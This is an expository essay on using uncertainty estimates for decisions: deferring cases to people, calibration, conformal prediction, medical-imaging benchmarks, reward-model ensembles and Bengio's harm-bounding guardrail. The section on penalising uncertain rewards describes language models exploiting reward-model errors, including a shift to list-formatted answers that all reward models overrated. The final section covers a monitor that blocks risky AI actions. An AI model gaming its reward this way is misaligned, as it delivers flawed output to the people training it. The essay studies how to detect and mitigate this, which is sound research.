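An uncertainty estimate is useful only if it changes what someone does. The simplest decision it can inform is whether to act on a classifier's prediction or defer the case to a person. Suppose a wrong prediction carries a loss of 10, deferring carries a loss of 1, and the person is always right. If p is the probability that the prediction is wrong, acting on it has an expected loss of 10p, so deferring is better whenever p exceeds 0.1. C. K. Chow worked out rules of this kind in 1957 for machines that recognise characters.

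Experts also make mistakes, so *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) includes the expert's error rate along with the cost of review. If a review costs 1 and an error costs 10, an expert who is wrong 5% of the time raises the cost of deferring from 1 to 1 + 10 × 0.05 = 1.5. The error probability above which the model should defer therefore rises from 0.10 to 0.15.

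The rule works only if p is right. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 cases are easy, with an error probability of 2%, and 400 are hard, with one of 25%. A calibrated network outputs these probabilities and defers the hard cases to a person. An overconfident network makes the same predictions but outputs error probabilities of 0.006% and 6%, so it defers none of them. The table assumes that the person is always right.

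| Who decides | Errors | Deferred | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated network | 12 | 400 | 520 |
| Overconfident network | 112 | 0 | 1,120 |
| A person, in every case | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Using the overconfident network costs more than twice as much as using the calibrated one, and more than using no network at all, even though both networks have the same accuracy and rank the cases in the same order of risk. Lowering the overconfident network's threshold from 0.1 to 0.01 would remove the difference, but finding that threshold requires labelled cases.

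### Temperature scaling

With some labelled cases held out from training, we can also correct the probabilities themselves. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed for modern networks in 2017, divides the network's outputs z before the softmax by a constant c:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/c}}$$

The user picks the c that gives the held-out cases the highest likelihood. In the example above, c = 2.5 turns the reported 6% into 25% and the 0.006% into 2%, so both are now right.

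Real networks are rarely wrong in such a convenient way, and one constant can't fix every error. For two classes, with activation aᵢ, label yᵢ (0 or 1) and corrected probability pᵢ, the best c satisfies

$$\sum_i a_i\,(y_i-p_i) = 0$$

The method makes one weighted sum of the errors zero on the held-out cases, so overconfidence at one level can still offset underconfidence at another.

Temperature scaling also does little to improve the order in which a network defers cases. It never changes that order with two classes, and occasionally does with three. For example, outputs of (2, 0, 0) give a confidence of 0.787 and outputs of (1.25, 0, −10) give 0.777, but dividing the outputs by 2 reverses the order, with confidences of 0.576 and 0.650. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares classifiers with an ideal one that accepts all its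 correct predictions before any wrong ones. A network with 80% accuracy and a perfect ordering could answer 80% of inputs without an error. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling lowered the ECE but left the distance from this ideal almost unchanged, while ensembles of five networks reduced it the most. This suggests using several networks to improve the order and a held-out set to correct the probabilities.

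### Deferral on medical images

Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) tested deferral on photographs of the retina in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*. The networks had to detect cases of diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, that were serious enough to need an ophthalmologist. The group trained the networks on 35,126 images from the United States, then tested them on more images from the same source and on 2,929 images from India, which came from different equipment and a different population. Each method referred the images with the highest total uncertainty to an expert, and the table gives its accuracy on the rest.

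| Method | US, all | US, surest 50% | India, all | India, surest 50% | India, surest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 88.6% | 95.9% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 85.4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.9% | 97.4% | 86.8% | 88.1% | 88.2% |
| Deep ensemble of 3 | 90.3% | 97.2% | 87.5% | 92.4% | 90.1% |
| Mean-field inference | 85.7% | 94.5% | 84.1% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Average of 3 mean-field networks | 87.8% | 95.4% | 87.0% | 93.7% | 94.0% |

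On US images, referral worked for every method in the table. With half the patients referred, dropout made errors on 2.6% of the rest, compared with 4.1% for the single network. At the costs above, the total per 100 patients is 63 with dropout and 70.5 with the single network.

On Indian images, the single network was wrong on 14.6% of the predictions it was most confident about, slightly more than its 13.8% over the whole set. Sending every patient to an expert would cost 100 per 100 patients. Referring only half would cost 112 with the single network, about 110 with dropout, 88 with the deep ensemble and about 82 with the three mean-field networks. But mean-field inference was the least accurate of these methods on US images, so someone choosing a method by its US results would not have picked it. The single network's problem also didn't show in the usual diagnostic score, since its AUROC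 for detecting the disease was higher on the Indian images (0.922) than on the US ones (0.874).

In a second test, the group left severe cases out of training. Dropout then had to refer about half of the severe cases to reach 100% accuracy on the rest, while the single network had to refer nearly 20 percentage points more. The other variational methods did worse than the single network.

The gain from an ensemble can be small when the single network is already well calibrated. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) sorted ultrasound images into those needing no biopsy, those needing a biopsy and those needing a radiologist's review. An ensemble of five networks wrongly suggested no biopsy for about five of the 3,574 malignant images (0.14%), while a single network did so for about nine (0.26%).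 Both sent about a third of all images to the radiologist. These figures may be optimistic, because the data don't identify patients, so images of one patient could appear in both the training and test sets.

Both policies used confidence to choose which images to defer. The group's main policy instead used mutual information, which measures disagreement among the five networks, and it missed 14 malignant images. Mutual information was also the worst of three measures at ranking errors. One likely reason is that it is low when all five networks make similarly uncertain predictions for an image, and errors are common on such images.

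Disagreement was more useful on a second data set, which the group tested without adjusting anything. ECE rose from 0.014 to 0.190, and only 77% of the images recommended for biopsy were malignant, against a target of 95%. The ensemble's members also disagreed more, a sign that the data were different, and only 20.5% of the images passed the disagreement threshold, which was meant to pass half. The radiologist would have reviewed 84% of the images, which is safer than carrying on as before but saves little work.

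One can train a network to decide when to defer instead of thresholding an uncertainty estimate. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) found that two such methods deferred the right images at first but deteriorated once they had deferred about 15% or 40% of the images. Methods based on uncertainty kept improving as they deferred more. All of them were overconfident, though, and the Bayesian network's uncertainties were so close to zero that a tiny change in the threshold greatly changed the deferral rate.

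### Would uncertainty have prevented the 2016 Tesla crash?

Papers on Bayesian deep learning often cite a crash in Florida in May 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove under the trailer of a lorry crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. Kendall and Gal wrote in 2017 that the perception system had confused the trailer's white side with bright sky, and that a system that could estimate its uncertainty would likely have avoided the disaster. The detail about the sky comes from Tesla's statement that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white trailer against it.

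The official investigations explained the crash differently, and neither agency's conclusions depend on a network having confidently mistaken a trailer for sky. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration closed its inquiry in January 2017 without finding a defect. It reported that the automatic braking was designed for rear-end collisions and was not expected to handle crossing traffic. The camera system was not built to recognise the side of a trailer, and the radar was designed to detect vehicles travelling in the same direction. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It also criticised a design that let the car driver stop paying attention for long periods.

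Uncertainty could have helped only if the system had computed it for objects it was never built to recognise, and Bayesian neural networks are unreliable at detecting such outliers. The car would also have needed a rule for acting on that uncertainty. Suppose missing an obstacle is 1,000 times as bad as braking unnecessarily, so braking is worthwhile when the probability of an obstacle exceeds about 0.001. If bridges and overhead signs produce the same vague signal 10,000 times for every real obstacle, the car should still not brake. A warning to the driver does much less harm than unnecessary braking, so it could have been justified at a lower probability. The safety administration estimated that the lorry was visible for at least seven seconds, so a warning might have worked. But the investigations give no reason to think that the system failed because it lacked a distribution over weights.

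### Does a posterior guarantee coverage?

In the medical tests, held-out data determined the thresholds. Melev and Kauermann (2025) argue in *Position* that checking against such data is essential, because a Bayesian posterior alone does not usefully quantify uncertainty. Bayes' rule gives the exact solution to the optimisation problem that variational inference solves approximately. That problem does not require a 90% interval to contain 90% of new observations, a property called coverage. They therefore regard the posterior as a weighted ensemble whose quality depends on the prior.

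The Bernstein–von Mises theorem shows that posterior intervals have the right coverage in large samples. But the theorem assumes far more data than parameters and a model that can represent the true data distribution, and neither condition usually holds for neural networks.

They demonstrated the problem on a linear regression with 20 coefficients, 30 training examples and known noise. They drew the true coefficients from a standard Gaussian, and tried priors of variance 2 centred at every whole number from −10 to 10. As the prior's centre moved away from zero, the coverage of the 90% intervals fell to about 50%, while their width stayed the same.

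Their remedy is to take another 30 examples and widen the intervals, moving further into the tails of the predictive distribution, until they contain at least 90% of the new observations. This restored the coverage for priors centred between −5 and 5. For priors centred outside that range, the remedy failed because the observations lay so far out in the tails that the computer could not represent the required probabilities. The remedy also failed when the model lacked an important input.

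The conceptual half of the argument is weak. A distribution can solve an optimisation problem and still be the correct set of beliefs given the prior, and Bayes' rule guarantees coverage on average over problems drawn from that prior. When the prior in Melev and Kauermann's own example is centred at zero, the true coefficients come from a narrower distribution than the prior assumes, so exact intervals should cover slightly more than 90% on average. They report a shortfall even there, probably because of numerical error or because they ran only ten repetitions. The practical half is sound, because real data sets do not come from networks drawn from the usual Gaussian prior.

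They leave the exact guarantee of the calibration step to future work, but it can be worked out by counting. If the intervals are just wide enough to cover 27 of 30 held-out observations, a new observation from the same source falls inside with an average probability of 27/31, or 87%. Widening them to cover 28 raises the probability to 90.3%. Conformal prediction builds in this correction.

### Conformal prediction

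Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, outputs a set of classes (or an interval) that contains the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The simplest version for a classifier works as follows:

1. For each of m held-out examples, compute the score 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct class.
2. Sort the scores and let q be the one in position 0.9(m + 1), rounded up. With 99 examples, this is the 90th smallest.
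3. For a new input, output every class whose score is at most q.

If q is 0.85, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.15, so an input with class probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 gets a set containing the first two.

The proof assumes only that the new example comes from the same source as the held-out ones, so that every ordering of the 100 scores is equally likely. The new score is then among the 90 smallest with a probability of at least 90%. This guarantee holds for any sample size, even if the network is badly calibrated and its prior is poorly chosen. Temperature scaling has no such finite-sample guarantee. Haußmann and colleagues point out that deep ensembles and Bayesian neural networks with approximate inference also have to rely on empirical checks.

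The coverage guarantee is an average over all cases. Coverage can average 90% even if it is 95% on common cases and 45% on a rare group that makes up a tenth of the total. Calibrating each class separately extends the guarantee to each class, but not to every subgroup of patients.

A conformal predictor's guarantee of 90% coverage over all cases doesn't guarantee 90% accuracy on the cases a system decides without deferring. Suppose the system acts only when the prediction set contains a single class, which happens in 40 cases out of 100. All ten of the allowed misses could fall among those 40, which would make 25% of its decisions wrong. Deciding by expected cost requires the probability of error for the case at hand, which temperature scaling estimates, though without a guarantee. An extension of conformal prediction called conformal risk control bounds the average of a loss the user chooses,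 so it can take unequal costs into account.

Like temperature scaling, conformal prediction is no longer justified when the data change, because the cutoff q was computed from the held-out cases. If 30% of the scores from a new hospital's scanner are above q, coverage falls to 70%, and the method can't detect this without new labels. Recalibrating on cases from that hospital restores the guarantee there. A Bayesian network or an ensemble can supply the probabilities that conformal prediction uses, and disagreement among its predictions may give some warning of the change, as it did with the thyroid images.

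### Penalising uncertain rewards

When another program optimises a network's output, it chooses the inputs itself and tends to find ones on which the network is wrong.

Developers of language models face this problem when they train on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answers higher scores. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that makes the reward model score it above every sound answer. Picking the highest-scoring of ten answers then selects a flawed one about 1% of the time. With 1,000 answers this rises to 63%, and with 12,500 it happens almost always. As the number of answers grows, true quality therefore rises at first and then falls, while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

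In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models from different random seeds and compared three ways to combine their scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The example below subtracts half the variance from the mean.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
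|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Bad, fools one model | 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 6.0 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Bad, fools all five | 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Between the first two answers, the mean picks the bad one and the other two rules pick the good one.

Checking true quality with people would have been expensive, so the group used a much larger reward model with 7 billion weights as the "gold" standard. This model also supplied the training preferences, a quarter of which the group flipped to imitate human disagreement. When they selected the best of up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single reward model. Using the ensemble's minimum score or penalising variance eliminated overoptimisation, but using the mean did not. Reinforcement learning also required a small penalty for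 moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which reduced performance.

Under a correct posterior, the average reward is the right thing to maximise, and choosing the best of many answers doesn't bias it. The mean fails, and subtracting a penalty makes sense, because five networks approximate that posterior poorly.

Versions that need less compute seem to work about as well. In 2024, Yang and colleagues applied Laplace-LoRA to a reward model and reported that penalising the model's uncertainty reduced overoptimisation when it was used to choose among many answers. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used one network with three output layers and reached gold scores similar to those of three separate networks.

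None of these methods can help with the third answer in the table, which every member overrates. Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that such shared errors are common. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than ensembles whose members shared pretraining, but neither kind eliminated the problem. For example, language models learned to format more of their answers as lists because all the reward models overrated lists. The gold-model experiments may understate this danger, since they can't reveal an error that the gold model shares with the models trained on its preferences.

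### Bounding the probability of harm

A more ambitious proposal uses a posterior to limit the probability that an AI system's action causes harm. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider a list of hypotheses about how the world works, each of which gives a probability of harm for any proposed action. Because the true hypothesis, h*, is unknown, they look for an upper bound on the probability of harm under it.

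The argument uses the fact that data generated by h* rarely count heavily against it. If h* is true, the expected value of 1/P(h*|D) never rises as data arrive. A standard inequality then implies that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of h* never falls below δ times its prior probability. On that condition,

$$P(\text{harm} \mid h^*) \;\le\; \max_{h:\; P(h \mid D)\,\ge\,\delta P(h^*)} P(\text{harm} \mid h)$$

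The true risk is at most the highest risk under any hypothesis that is still plausible. A guardrail would block an action if this maximum is too high.

Suppose the truth has a prior probability of 0.01 and δ is 0.05, so the bound includes every hypothesis with a posterior probability of at least 0.0005. One hypothesis has a posterior probability of 0.999 and gives an action a 0.0001 probability of harm. Another has a posterior probability of 0.001 and gives the same action a 0.5 probability of harm. The Bayesian model average is only about 0.0006, but the bound is 0.5 because it takes the highest probability of harm among the included hypotheses. A guardrail with a limit of 1% would therefore block the action if it used the bound and allow it if it used the average.

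The bound assumes that the prior gives the true hypothesis some probability, and the user needs a lower limit on that probability to set the cutoff. If the true hypothesis is missing from the list, the bound doesn't apply to the real risk. A longer list is less likely to omit it but makes the guardrail more cautious. With a million equally likely hypotheses, the cutoff is 0.00000005, and for almost any useful action, some hypothesis above the cutoff will probably predict too high a risk of harm. The usual Gaussian prior over network weights violates the assumption because it gives every individual setting of the weights a probability of zero. An approximate posterior that is too narrow can also exclude the one hypothesis that would have predicted the harm.

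In 2025, Bengio and co-authors made this idea part of a larger plan called Scientist AI, and Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to pursue it. The proposed system would have no goals of its own. One part would generate hypotheses that explain the data, and another would answer questions by averaging over them. The system could estimate the risk of an action planned by a separate AI agent and block it if the risk is too high. The hypotheses would be explanations of the world rather than settings of a network's weights, which makes it easier to imagine a prior that includes something close to the truth. But a neural network would still have to learn to sample these hypotheses in proportion to their posterior probability, and the theorem does not cover errors in that step.
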